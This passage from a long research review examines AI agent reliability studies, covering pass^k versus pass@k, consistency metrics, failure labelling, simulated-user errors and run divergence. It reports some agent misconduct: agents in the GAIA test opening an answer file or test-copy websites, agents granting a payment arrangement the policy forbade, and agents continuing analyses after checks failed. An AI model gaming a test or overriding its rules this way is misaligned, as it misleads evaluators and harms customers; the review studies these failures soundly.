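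Each task counts as a single yes or no for pass^20, so the usual formula for a proportion applies with 507 observations. GPT-5.2's 8.7% has a 95% interval of roughly 6% to 11%, which excludes the published 11.75%. Milletarì and Kundu warn that an error bar around a biased estimate does not include the bias, so a narrow interval here does not rule out bias. The intervals for Opus 5 and Astra extend more than four points either way, so their order on pass^20 remains uncertain.

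All these intervals assume that the tasks are independent draws from the work of interest. Li and colleagues selected the tasks, and if their selection is unrepresentative, more runs will not correct it.

### What the failure labels record

Li and colleagues sorted each failed run into one of four types by applying fixed rules to its trajectory. The average shares across 14 models were:

| Label | Share of failed runs | What the rule looks for |
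|---|---|---|
| Tool usage | 79.9% | A tool error, failed precondition or unsuccessful lookup from which the agent did not recover |
| Wrong state update | 10.3% | A completed change that left the records in the wrong state |
| Incomplete user resolution | 7.0% | An unfinished or premature reply to the user |
| No state-changing action | 2.9% | A required change that the agent never attempted |

Tool usage made up an even larger share for the strongest models, reaching 97.0% for Astra and 96.4% for Claude Opus 5. The labeling rules run in a fixed order, starting with tool usage, and the first match decides the label. A run with a failed lookup that the agent never recovered from and an unrelated wrong refund therefore counts as tool usage. Because of this ordering, the high shares don't establish that these agents mainly need to handle tools better.

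Daniel Wright's request shows how the label can miss the first mistake. The run is labeled "tool usage" because the system rejected the agent's call, but the agent had already gone wrong by trying to add new access without revoking the old. The rejection resulted from that mistake and gave the agent a chance to fix it. Li and colleagues treat the missing support ticket as a further consequence of the rejected call, but the rejection didn't prevent the agent from opening one. The run therefore looks like a short cascade plus a separate omission.

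In another case, a shop customer demanded compensation for a late stand mixer. The agent marked the support ticket as solved when it should have stayed on hold, and its last message was the fragment "In the meantime?" The rules labelled the run an incomplete user resolution because of the fragment. But this task's checks covered only the database, so the run failed because of the ticket's status, not the fragment.

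The labels also lack a comparison with successful runs, which contain tool errors too. In one successful run, GPT-5.4 looked up a customer's membership and received an error because the customer had none. The error was useful, and the agent then created the membership. To test whether unrecovered errors predict failure, Li and colleagues would need to count them in successful runs of the same tasks. They describe the labels as observable diagnostics, not unique causal explanations.

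Some failures involve no tool errors. A customer of the insurer asked for more time to pay $210. The agent looked up her history and found two earlier payment arrangements, the most the policy allowed her in a year. It recorded this in a ticket and then granted a third.

### Mistakes by the simulated user

As in τ²-bench, mistakes by the simulated user can make an agent look inconsistent. To see how often they occur, Li and colleagues had two language models check 19,390 of the user's follow-up messages. The models flagged 6.3% as containing a contradiction or an unsupported claim that could affect the task.

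Two people then reviewed 60 flagged and 60 unflagged messages. They agreed with all 60 unflagged labels but, after settling their differences, confirmed only 34 of the flagged ones. If the same proportion of all flags is correct, about 3.6% of messages were correctly flagged. The true error rate could be higher, because a sample of 60 can't rule out missed errors in a few percent of the unflagged messages.

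The rate of flagged messages from the simulated user varied widely with the agent it was talking to, from 0.4% with Qwen3.6-27B to 23.9% with GPT-5.2. It was 1.7% with Claude Opus 5 and 10.4% with GPT-5.4. An agent that asks for details the simulated user doesn't have may lead it to invent more, but the audit didn't test this. It also didn't measure how many flagged messages changed the result of a run. The simulated user could therefore explain some of the difference in consistency between models, but the audit doesn't show how much.

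### Training on the test's own checks

Li and colleagues also used Thinkingbox to train Qwen3.8-27B by reinforcement learning on 187 tasks outside the test set. The model received a reward only if a run passed every check. Its pass@1 on the 507 test tasks rose from 51.7% to 60.8%, slightly above Astra's. The gain ranged from 3.9 points on the shop tasks to 14.5 points on the bank tasks.

Milletarì and Kundu compared the model's repeated runs before and after training. Its pass@20 barely changed, and even the difference in pass@5 was too small to distinguish from noise. Its pass^5 and pass^20 both rose, though the researchers claim only that the point estimates are higher. The training seems mainly to have made the model more reliable on tasks it could already sometimes solve.

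The training design favours this outcome. The method, GRPO, compares several attempts at the same task, here eight, and reinforces the behaviour of the better ones. When all eight succeed or all eight fail, the model has nothing to learn from. Li and colleagues also left out tasks that the untrained model almost never or almost always solved. So the experiment is good evidence that training can make occasional success more regular, but weak evidence about whether it could teach a model to solve tasks it had never solved.

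The improvement was uneven, with the observed success rate rising on 291 tasks, falling on 126 and staying the same on 90. Some of the declines are due to chance, since each rate comes from a limited number of runs. The reported standard error for the gain at the bank, 1.2 points, is about what run-to-run noise alone would produce. Measured against that error, the gain shows that the model improved on these 104 tasks, but the error understates the uncertainty about gains on other banking tasks.

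### When the right action is to stop

*DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 97 data-analysis tasks based on industrial quality control, a different kind of work. The agent must check that its data are fit for each analysis, and stop or change its approach if they aren't. For example, figures for how well a factory process meets its specifications are meaningless if the process is unstable.

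Thirteen models attempted each task three times. Their pass@3 ranged from 23% to 37% and their pass^3 from 10% to 29%. The gap appears here too, but repeated failure is the larger problem, because every model failed at least 63% of the tasks on all three attempts.

Much of that failure comes from agents continuing when they shouldn't. Peng and colleagues built pairs of tasks that present the same decision with different data, so that the agent should continue in one and not in the other. The agents chose correctly 92% of the time when they should continue and 19% of the time when they shouldn't. They often had the information they needed, as the insurance agent did. In 272 decisions where they should not have continued, the agents correctly reported the result of the failed check, but they continued anyway in 201 of them.

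The scoring counts running a forbidden analysis as an error even if the agent leaves the result out of its report. Experts who read a sample of the reports estimated that agents acted on invalid evidence in 47% of the cases where they should have stopped or changed course.

When Peng and colleagues told GPT-6 Astra that a justified stop counted as completing the task, its accuracy on decisions not to continue rose from 23% to 79%, while its accuracy on decisions to continue fell from 82% to 67%. Most other models changed much less. Astra could evidently recognize many of the failed checks it had been ignoring, so an agent that fails a task on every attempt may still be able to do it under different instructions.

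## The Princeton reliability study: whether newer models are more consistent

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) examined how reliability changed over time, whereas Li and colleagues compared models side by side on a single test. The Princeton University team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They concluded that two years of rapid gains in accuracy (pass@1) had brought only small gains in reliability.

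The study tested the models on two benchmarks. The first was the set of 26 τ-bench airline tasks for which Cuadron and colleagues found no errors in the answer key. The second was GAIA, which has 165 questions that an agent answers by browsing the web, reading files and running code. One question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands.

Rabanser and colleagues took their idea of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and divided it into four dimensions. Consistency is how similarly an agent's repeated runs of a task turn out. Robustness is how well it handles faulty tools, reformatted data and reworded instructions. Predictability is how well its stated confidence matches its results. Safety is how rarely it breaks rules, and how little harm follows when it does.

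The paper says each task was run five times, but the final τ-bench scores fit three runs per task. GPT-5.5's accuracy of 79.5% matches 62 successes in 78 runs, which is three runs of each of the 26 tasks. Five runs of each task would total 130, and no number of successes in 130 runs rounds to 79.5%. The accuracy and consistency scores of six other models also fit three runs per task. Each model's result on these tasks therefore rests on little data.

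### Why runs differ at temperature zero

Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero where they could. That removes the random choice of tokens, but runs still differ, mainly because of rounding.

Computers store most numbers to a limited precision and round after each operation, so the order of additions can change the total. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. A language model performs billions of such operations for each token. Its server handles requests from many users in batches, and the size of a batch can change the order in which the chip adds the numbers. The load on the server can therefore shift the model's probabilities very slightly. If two tokens are almost tied, that shift can change which one the model picks, and two runs of the same prompt then continue from different text.

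Operators can remove this source of variation with software that adds the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, though this usually makes the model slower. Identical requests then produce identical answers. But the agent can still fail the same way every time, and a customer who words the request differently may still get a different result.

Rabanser and colleagues couldn't hold the temperature at zero for every model. Users can't set it on reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, so these ran on their default settings. By the paper's classification, four of the seven models released since November 2025 are reasoning models, compared with only two of the eight older ones. The newer group was therefore subject to more randomness, which may hide some improvement.

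### The outcome-consistency formula

Outcome consistency is the measure closest to this report's subject. For one task it is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded, and the agent's score is the average over tasks. The formula comes from the variance of a pass-or-fail result, p(1 − p), which peaks at 0.25 when half the runs succeed. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from one gives 1 − 4p(1 − p), which equals (2p − 1)².

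| Successes in five runs | Score in the final version | Score in the preprint |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 or 1 | 0.36 | 0 |
| 3 or 2 | 0.04 | 0 |

Four readers independently reported a mistake in the preprint. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a website with the study's current results, explains the mistake. The original formula divided the variance in a task's results by the largest value possible for that success rate, but it used a variance inflated to correct for small samples. With five runs, the ratio was 1.25 for every task with mixed results. Subtracting it from one gave −0.25, which the software raised to zero, so a task with four successes in five scored the same as one with three.

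The old scores can still be used to calculate the capability-consistency gap. Since only unanimous tasks counted, each score is the share of tasks on which all five runs agreed, and the gap at k = 5 is one minus that score. Princeton's *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, which still shows the preprint's results, has scores from 0.31 to 0.77 for 13 agents, so their gaps ranged from 23 to 69 percentage points.

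The corrected formula measures consistency across the runs that took place, and it tends to overstate an agent's long-run consistency. An agent that tossed a coin on every task should score zero, but it would average 0.20 with five runs and 0.33 with three because some runs would agree by chance.

An agent that always fails also has an outcome consistency of 1, so a high score is good only if accuracy is high too. On GAIA, the least accurate agent succeeded on 12.9% of runs, but its outcome consistency of 0.84 tied for the highest of the 15 agents.

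### Two years of models

On the airline tasks, Claude 3 Haiku, the oldest model in the study, succeeded on 16 of its 78 runs, and GPT-5.5, from April 2026, failed on 16 of its 78. The consistency formula treats successes and failures alike, so accuracy gives neither model an advantage, which makes the comparison unusually clean. Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports an outcome consistency of 0.761 for Haiku, and Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports 0.829 for GPT-5.5. With three runs per task, these scores mean that results varied on seven of the 26 tasks for Haiku and on five for GPT-5.5. Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* implies six for GPT-5.2, from December 2025.

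The gap at k = 3 shrank from 27 points to 19, a difference of two tasks that could easily be chance. Pass^3 changed far more. The published scores don't determine it exactly, but they imply that Haiku passed every run on at most three tasks, GPT-5.2 on 12 or 13, and GPT-5.5 on 18 or 19. GPT-5.5 succeeded every time on most of the tasks that Haiku failed every time. An airline would care much more about that improvement than about a two-task change in the gap.

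Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists an overall consistency of 0.84 on τ-bench's airline tasks but only 0.61 on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's fixed set of tools makes consistent behaviour easier, whereas an agent on the open web can go wrong in more ways. They add that other differences between the tests may also matter.

While preparing the final version, the team also found that agents taking the GAIA test could open a file containing the correct answer, and that some went straight to websites that host copies of the test. An agent that looks up the answers will appear both accurate and consistent. The team removed the answers from the file and blocked common sites that host GAIA, so the final scores are more trustworthy than the preprint's.

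Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones. Princeton's *Provider* page for Google has results for two pairs of models, in which Flash is the cheaper version:

| Model | Outcome consistency, GAIA | Outcome consistency, airline | Accuracy, GAIA | Accuracy, airline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.73 | 0.73 | 46.7% | 59.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.73 | 0.66 | 52.5% | 71.8% |
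| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.84 | 0.86 | 79.2% | 80.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.83 | 0.79 | 76.2% | 82.1% |

Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they know more ways to solve a task. The table only weakly supports this. On GAIA, the two models in each pair score almost the same. On the airline tasks, Flash leads by two tasks in each pair, and Gemini 3.5 Flash is also three months newer than Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table is stronger evidence that Google's models became more consistent between generations, by about 0.1 on GAIA.

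The study also compared the actions that agents took across runs. One score measures whether two runs use the same types of action in similar proportions. Another counts the insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one run's sequence of actions into the other's. Every agent did better on the first, and Rabanser and colleagues conclude that agents reliably choose similar actions but vary the order.

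Part of that difference comes from the scales. Suppose one run makes three lookups and then an update, and another makes two lookups and then two updates. They score about 0.95 for similar proportions but 0.75 for similar sequence, even though both do their lookups before their updates. To isolate the effect of order, the study would need to compare runs with identical sets of actions. A different order may also be harmless, as when an agent looks up two reservations and either could come first.

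### Confidence and self-knowledge

After each run, the researchers asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. They scored these ratings in two ways. Calibration measures how close the stated confidence is to the actual success rate. If an agent is well calibrated, runs it rates at 80 succeed about 80% of the time. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher rating than a randomly chosen failure, and a score of 0.5 means the ratings do no better than chance at separating the two. A company that wants to send doubtful cases to a person mainly needs good discrimination.

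Calibration improved in most of the newer models, while discrimination rose on the airline tasks and stayed flat or fell on GAIA. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, calibration on the airline tasks rose from 0.73 to 0.89 and discrimination from 0.57 to 0.72, although the 0.72 depends on just 16 failed runs. From Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash, calibration on GAIA rose from 0.63 to 0.79, but discrimination fell from 0.77 to 0.57.

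An agent's calibration score can improve without the agent getting better at judging whether it succeeded. An agent that claimed complete certainty after every run would have a calibration score equal to its accuracy. Gemini 3.5 Flash comes very close to this, with an accuracy of 80.8% and a calibration of 0.81 on the airline tasks, and 79.2% and 0.79 on GAIA. Its discrimination is also near 0.5 on both. The simplest explanation is that it reports high confidence on nearly every task and is now right more often. GPT-5.5's calibration on the airline tasks is well above its accuracy, so its improvement doesn't come only from getting more tasks right.

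### Whether reliability is only accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues address in an appendix the objection to the project that a capable enough model will also be reliable. They answer that this holds only in the limit of perfect accuracy, where a model always succeeds and is therefore perfectly consistent and can truthfully claim complete confidence. Current agents are far from that limit on realistic tests, and below it two agents with the same accuracy can differ as much as the imaginary agents A and B.

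The scores support this reply. On GAIA, Princeton HAL lists one agent with 30.8% accuracy and an outcome consistency of 0.73, and another with 33.2% accuracy and a consistency of 0.58. With 165 questions, chance is unlikely to explain such a large difference in consistency between agents of similar accuracy.

However, the objection gains force well before accuracy is perfect. An agent with accuracy a can't have a true outcome consistency below (2a − 1)², which is its consistency if it is equally likely to succeed on every task. This minimum is 0.36 at 80% accuracy, 0.81 at 95% and 0.96 at 99%, so two agents at 99% can hardly differ in consistency. LongCat has already reached that range on the telecom tasks of τ²-bench.

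Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan set a much higher bar in *New Paper*, a post that accompanied the preprint. They argue that accuracy would have to reach between 99.9% and 99.999% before reliability stopped mattering for high-stakes autonomous work, and they doubt that language-model agents are on track for this. Their threshold reflects the harm that the remaining failures can do. An agent that sends a large refund to a stranger in one run out of a hundred is a serious problem even if its consistency score is 0.96.

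### What goes into the average

The claim that reliability lags behind accuracy depends heavily on how the study combines its scores. Overall reliability is the plain average of consistency, predictability and robustness. Consistency is itself the average of three scores: outcome consistency, how similar the routes are, and how steady cost and running time are. Outcome consistency therefore makes up only a ninth of the total.

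The oldest and newest models in the study show where the overall gain came from:

| Average over both tests | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | Gemini 3.5 Flash (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 80.0% |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| Consistency | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Predictability | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| Robustness | 0.92 | 0.97 |

Without predictability, the gain in reliability would be 0.05 instead of 0.16. The other models follow the same pattern. Across all 15 models, accuracy correlates at 0.93 with predictability, 0.54 with consistency and 0.31 with robustness. A 10-point increase in accuracy is associated with an increase of about 2.6 points in overall reliability on a 100-point scale, and predictability accounts for roughly three quarters of that increase.

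Predictability rises with accuracy almost automatically. The study scores it as one minus the average squared difference between an agent's confidence, from 0 to 1, and its result, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. An agent that claims 90% confidence after every run scores 0.35 if it succeeds on 20% of runs and 0.83 if it succeeds on 80%, although its confidence doesn't distinguish successes from failures in either case. This metric clearly depends on raw accuracy, even though the paper describes its metrics as independent of it. So the objection is largely right about predictability, the part of reliability that improved most.

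Robustness had little room to improve, since all 15 agents scored between 0.84 and 0.99. The scores were high partly because the test for faulty tools was mild. The software injected a fault into 20% of tool calls, but according to the published pseudocode it then automatically retried the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. An agent would see the fault only if all three retries failed, or in 2.1% of calls.

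Rabanser and colleagues found that agents handled technical faults well but often did worse when GPT-4o reworded their instructions in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations such as "pls". They call this result counterintuitive. It may have occurred because the agents faced the new wording on every run but a technical fault on very few calls.

The researchers left safety out of the average because an average can hide rare but severe harm. On the airline tasks, safety improved more than any other measure except accuracy and predictability. According to a language model that checked the records, Claude 3 Haiku followed all the rules in 36% of cases and GPT-5.5 in 94%. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

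Progress in reliability could thus look fast or almost absent, depending on which components are chosen. Consistency alone gives the strongest case for slow progress, since the averages for the two models in the table differ by only 0.05, but even there Haiku's high score reflects consistent failure. *New Paper* also acknowledges that even if reliability improves more slowly than accuracy, its progress may not be slow in absolute terms, since a straight-line projection of the preprint's trend would reach perfect reliability in about three years. It predicts that progress won't follow a straight line, because each tenfold reduction in unreliability will be as hard as the last.

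### Models released since

The newest models in the study are Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. In late November 2026, the tracker still listed the same 15 agents. The developers have since released several newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

In the Thinkingbox results for OpenAI's models, the gap at k = 20 stayed between 66 and 76 points from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6-sol, which resembles the plateau that Rabanser and colleagues describe. It then fell sharply for GPT-6 Astra. Astra's pass@1 was seven points lower than GPT-5.4's, so greater accuracy can't explain its greater consistency.

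## Repeated runs of the same task: where successful and failed runs part

The Thinkingbox and Princeton results show how often an agent's runs of the same task disagree, but not why. To look for causes, researchers compare one model's successful and failed runs of the same task.

Lee made this comparison with published records from Toolathlon, a test in which agents use software such as Gmail, Notion and Kubernetes. A typical task takes about 20 turns of tool use. Of the 2,286 model-task pairs with three complete runs, 65.0% failed every time, 12.5% succeeded every time, and 22.5% (515 pairs) had mixed results. Runs in a mixed pair share the same model and task, so differences in model ability or task difficulty can't explain why some succeeded and others failed.

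As in the Princeton results, a weak agent can look consistent because it nearly always fails. At k = 3, the gap between the share of tasks solved at least once and the share solved all three times was 26.8 points for Claude 4.5 Opus and 7.6 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini's gap was small because it solved only 7.6% of the tasks even once, and none of them all three times. Claude solved about half of the tasks in all three runs, among those it solved at least once.

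### The canonical path

For each task, Lee lists the tools that more than half of the successful runs used and calls this list the canonical path. Order doesn't matter, and repeated calls count once. A run's closeness to the path is the number of tools that appear in both the run and the path, divided by the number that appear in either. A run that uses exactly the canonical tools scores 1.

One task was to produce a GitHub milestone based on structured data. Its path had three tools: one to fetch data, one to write a file and one to declare the task finished. GLM-4.6 succeeded in six steps on one run. On another, it made the same choices for five steps, then switched to a tool for fetching web pages, made 32 more calls off the path, and stopped without writing the file. A run that used only the two fetching tools would have a closeness of 0.25, because the run and the path would include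 four different tools between them and have one in common.

Across the 488 mixed pairs with enough data, successful runs were closer to the path than failed ones by an average of 0.060 (95% interval 0.043 to 0.077). Lee estimates that a difference of this size is associated with a 5.3-point higher chance of success. The successful runs were closer in 59.8% of pairs, compared with about half expected by chance. The association is real but modest, and other factors explain most of the difference between successful and failed runs.

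Some of the difference also comes from the method itself, because successful runs define the path. Lee removes the most obvious circularity by leaving out every run from the tested model's own family, such as all Claude models. Without this exclusion, the difference would have been 0.082. Lee also tried leaving out tools named after the task's application, such as Notion tools in a Notion task, and the difference fell to 0.036.

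Neither check removes the tools that complete a task. If the task is to produce a file, never calling the tool that writes it is itself the failure. A run that gets stuck may also never call the tool that declares the task finished. Both tools have generic names, so they stay in the path even in the strictest check. Lee could test how much they matter by dropping them from the path and measuring the difference again.

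### When the runs part

Lee also measured the difference in closeness at five points in each run:

| Share of the run completed | Successful minus failed runs |
|---|---|
| 10% | −0.002 |
| 25% | 0.011 |
| 50% | 0.012 |
| 75% | 0.015 |
| 100% | 0.039 |

The difference first becomes statistically significant at 75%. Lee concludes that agents drift gradually off the path, and that a single early mistake can't be the usual cause of failure.

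The numbers don't support such a firm conclusion. The difference hardly changes between 25% and 75% of the run, then more than doubles in the last quarter. Either missing final steps or gradual drift would produce this pattern. The interval at the halfway point runs from −0.002 to 0.026, so the true difference could be as large as the one measured at 75%. In the milestone example, the failed run left the path at step 6 of 38.

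The final figure in the table is also well below 0.060. It excludes runs with fewer than four tool calls and some pairs with too little data. A run that stops after three calls will miss many of the canonical tools, so very short runs may account for a good part of the original difference.

This measure can also miss an early mistake because it records only the names of the tools the agent calls, not the inputs. In the τ-bench run where the agent exchanged only the keyboard, the first mistake was a call to the right tool with an incomplete list of items. The measure would have shown the run leaving the path only later, when the agent handed the customer to a human. An early mistake that cascades can therefore look like late drift.

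Bjarnason and colleagues found that the text of two runs of a coding task typically diverges within the first 1% of tokens, even at temperature zero. In one example, Qwen3-32B was asked twice to add a method to Django, a framework for building websites. The two runs were identical for 93 tokens. Then the model planned to "search for the Paginator class" in one run and to "check the Django source code" in the other. In the first run, it searched a single file and eventually put the new method in the wrong place, which broke the program. In the second, it searched a whole directory and succeeded. Both searches used the same tool, so they would count as identical under Lee's measure.

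Bjarnason and colleagues say the change in wording cascaded into opposite outcomes. But pairs of runs differ this early whether or not their results differ, and the failed run still found the right file. To test whether the wording mattered, they would need to resume many runs from each version of the sentence and compare success rates.

Agreement between runs in their early actions is a poor guide to the result. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026), four models answered 200 trivia questions ten times each by searching a small set of documents. Agreement between a model's runs at the second step was little better than chance at predicting whether its most common answer was right.

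### Whether one wrong turn leads to another

Lee's most direct evidence for compounding comes from 35,045 pairs of consecutive tool calls. After an off-path call, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be off the path too, against a usual rate of 18.1%. The estimate compares calls within the same run, so it doesn't just reflect some runs having more off-path calls than others.

Calls off the path would cluster even if none of them were mistakes. An agent that opens a web page instead of a data file may need several off-path calls to read it. The clustering was also nearly as strong in successful runs (20.7 points) as in failed runs (24.7 points). Agents evidently often succeed despite leaving the usual path. In *How GUI Agents Fail* (2026), a study of agents that operate software through its screen, 51% of 1,294 successful runs contained a detour or a loop.

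A detour can make a run fail by leaving the agent too few steps to finish the task. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test on business software, describes an agent spending 50 steps on an unproductive approach to an unfamiliar part of the screen. This isn't an error cascade, because the later steps don't rely on anything false.

Lee argues that the differences between runs are as good as randomly assigned, since they arise only from chance in the model's sampling. The sampling is random, but it affects much more than the choice of tools. An agent that happens to misread a date may then call unusual tools to make sense of the records, and also fail. Closeness to the path would predict the failure without having caused it. Lee acknowledges that some unobserved difference between runs could cause both the drift and the failure, and proposes to settle the matter by copying a run at the point where it drifts,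 steering one copy back towards the path, and leaving the other alone.

### What a restart would gain

Lee estimates that restarting the third of runs furthest from the path, at 75% of their length, would raise the success rate of those runs from 44.9% to 53.7%. Lee calculated this without restarting any runs, assuming that a restarted run would be as close to the path as the successful runs of the same pair and that closeness causes success.

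The first assumption is too generous. A restart is another attempt, and attempts in the mixed pairs succeeded 49.4% of the time. If restarted runs did the same, the gain would be about half of what Lee projects. A company would also have trouble applying the rule, because nobody knows when a live run is 75% complete. Restarting also wouldn't undo any emails the agent had sent or records it had changed.

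### The same tools with different details

Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, measured agents' choice of tools separately from the arguments, or inputs, they gave those tools. Six models each attempted 19 office tasks ten times, for a total of 1,140 runs. One task was to find Alice's email address and tell her that a meeting had moved. The simulated tools always returned the same result for the same input, so all the variation came from the models.

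On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity between runs was 0.87 for the sequence of tools and 0.69 for the arguments. Yagubyan concludes that agents reliably choose the same procedure but vary in the arguments they supply. The scoring exaggerates this contrast because it compares arguments step by step and gives a zero wherever two runs call different tools. If one run begins with an extra lookup, its later calls no longer line up with the other run's, so the argument score can fall sharply even when those calls are identical. The sequence score deducts only for the extra call.

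When a model's tool sequences were more similar across runs than the median, 90.2% of its runs were correct, compared with 61.2% in the remaining cases. The similarity of arguments had no clear relationship with correctness, and Yagubyan calls variation in arguments benign. As in Lee's study, the method accounts for part of the first result. The marking scheme requires certain tools, so a run that skips one is marked wrong and also differs from the other runs. The result for arguments depends on the tasks. Two wordings of an email may be equally good, but Claude Opus 4.1 made an error in the arguments when it charged an airline customer $2,010 to the wrong payment method.

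Yagubyan also found that 60% of the time, runs first differed within the first two tool calls, and recommended monitoring those calls. But even the hard tasks took only three calls on average, so the first two calls make up most of a run. The finding is therefore weak evidence about tasks with 20 or 50 steps.

Vague requests made agents less consistent. Argument similarity was 0.52 on requests such as "What should I focus on this week?", compared with 0.72 on clearer tasks. This isn't necessarily a fault, since such requests have several reasonable answers.

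Raj, Krishna and colleagues (2026) altered the tasks between runs in *Consistency as a Testable Property*, a working paper from the Indian Institute of Management Bangalore. They tested two agents, one on GPT-5-mini and the other on Kimi-K2, with three attempts at each version of a task. The tasks covered software repair, data processing and choosing the right function for a request. Some alterations reworded the instructions, and others changed the files or tools.

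In one alteration, the agent had to fetch the description of a software bug from a simulated issue tracker instead of reading it in the instructions. GPT-5-mini still used its tools in similar proportions (0.970), but the order was much less similar (0.584). For Kimi-K2, the figures were 0.931 and 0.549. Raj and colleagues infer that the agents choose the right tools but struggle to use them in the right order. But consulting the tracker requires extra calls at the start, so some change of order is necessary.

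Even without an alteration, repeated runs would differ. The paper gives a formula for separating the two effects:

average similarity among original runs + average similarity among altered runs − 2 × average similarity between the two groups

If the alteration makes no difference, the result should be close to zero, however much the agent varies from run to run.

The paper also estimates where runs diverge, on a scale from 0 (the start of a run) to 1 (the end). For Kimi-K2, the average was about 0.4 in software repair and 0.48 in data tasks with shuffled column headings. In the data tasks, the agent explored the database the same way each time, and its runs diverged once it began writing queries with the column names. Raj and colleagues warn that GPT-5-mini's much earlier figure in the same data tasks, 0.22, is an artefact. Nearly all of that agent's actions carry the same label, for running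 a command, so when one run has an extra command, the software that aligns the runs can't identify which one it is and tends to place it at the start. The shared label would also make any two of the agent's runs look alike in the proportions of tools used.

Some of the rewordings changed the task itself. One replaced maroon with burgundy in a request for colour values, and the agent failed the new version. An agent that correctly looks up burgundy will appear inconsistent if the answer key still has the values for maroon.

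### Making the same mistake every time

All these comparisons need runs that differ, so they miss the failures that an agent repeats. In *Consistency Amplifies*, Mehta (2026) gave three models ten bugs to repair in Astropy, a software library for astronomers, with five attempts at each bug. Claude 4.5 Sonnet fixed five of the bugs every time, two on some attempts, and three never. Those last three account for 15 of its 21 failures (71%). According to Mehta, Claude misunderstood each of them in the same way on all five runs.

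In one of them, Astropy was silently converting a certain kind of data when a user added it to a table. To pass the tests, the agent had to remove the conversion. In every run, Claude instead kept it and added a warning that the behaviour would change, taking 30 to 50 steps. GPT-5 made a similar mistake in about seven steps. The much weaker Llama 3.1 70B removed the conversion in one of its five runs and passed.

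Mehta argues from such cases that consistency amplifies whatever the agent has understood, right or wrong. Arithmetic shows how this works. Suppose an agent reads one task correctly on 80% of runs and another on 20%, and its success depends only on the reading. If its developers make it always choose its most common reading, it will always pass the first task and always fail the second:

| Average over the two tasks | Before | After |
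|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 50% | 50% |
| pass@5 | 83.6% | 50% |
| pass^5 | 16.4% | 50% |
| Gap at k = 5 | 67.2 points | 0 points |

The gap disappears, but the average customer is no better off. The agent also no longer has occasional successes on the second task for retries to find or for training to reinforce.

The experiment itself is weaker evidence that consistency has this effect. Mehta measured consistency by how much the number of steps varied, and within each model this had no significant relationship with success. Nor were repeated failures particular to Claude, the steadiest of the three models by that measure. The results for each bug give these totals:

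| Model | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass^5 | Failures on bugs it never fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 58% | 70% | 50% | 15 of 21 (71%) |
| GPT-5 | 32% | 50% | 10% | 25 of 34 (74%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4% | 20% | 0% | 40 of 48 (83%) |

An even larger share of the other two models' failures came on bugs they never fixed, though Mehta reports a count of repeated misreadings only for Claude. That count covers just three tasks, and Mehta judged the runs knowing which had failed. The tests may also be too narrow, as some of τ-bench's answer keys were. Programmers often warn users before removing a feature, so Claude's repair could be defensible even though it failed.

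An expanded version of the study, with 50 tasks and four models, gives firmer evidence of repeated failure. On 19 of the tasks, GPT-5 consistently submitted repairs that failed the tests. Llama 4, the least accurate model, did so on 33. In an automatic comparison, these repairs resembled one another across runs much more than the failed repairs on other tasks did. At least three of the four models consistently failed the same seven tasks, which suggests that something in the bug reports or the tests leads models to make the same mistake.

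Consistent behaviour still went with correct answers on the trivia questions. When a model followed at most two different sequences of actions in ten runs, it was right 82% to 87% of the time, compared with 41% to 65% when it followed four or more. Much of that difference arises because easy questions produce both consistent behaviour and correct answers. Among easy questions alone, there was no such difference for Claude. Of Claude's errors, 61% came on questions where it behaved consistently, compared with 25% of Llama's. But Claude behaved consistently on 78% of all the questions, so it still made errors more often on the questions where its behaviour was inconsistent.

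When an agent misreads a task the same way each time, the error is hard to detect by running the agent again, because the runs agree. Simple reminders also do little to prevent these misreadings. In the expanded coding study, an instruction meant to guard against misinterpretation barely changed success rates. GPT-5 succeeded 46.0% of the time with the instruction and 44.4% without it, while Claude succeeded 64.8% of the time with it and 65.2% without it.

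## Requests given in pieces: how early assumptions spoil a conversation

A model can also misread a task because the user hasn't finished describing it. An airline customer might open with a request to change a flight and mention the price limit three messages later. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models the same tasks either whole or in pieces. Across more than 200,000 simulated conversations, every model did worse when the tasks came in pieces.

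Each of the roughly 600 tasks required the model to write a Python function, a database query, a set of software commands, the answer to an arithmetic problem, a caption for a table or a summary of documents. The models weren't agents, because they only wrote replies and didn't operate tools. But they reread their earlier replies on each turn, so an early mistake could spread as it does in an agent's run.

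### Splitting a request

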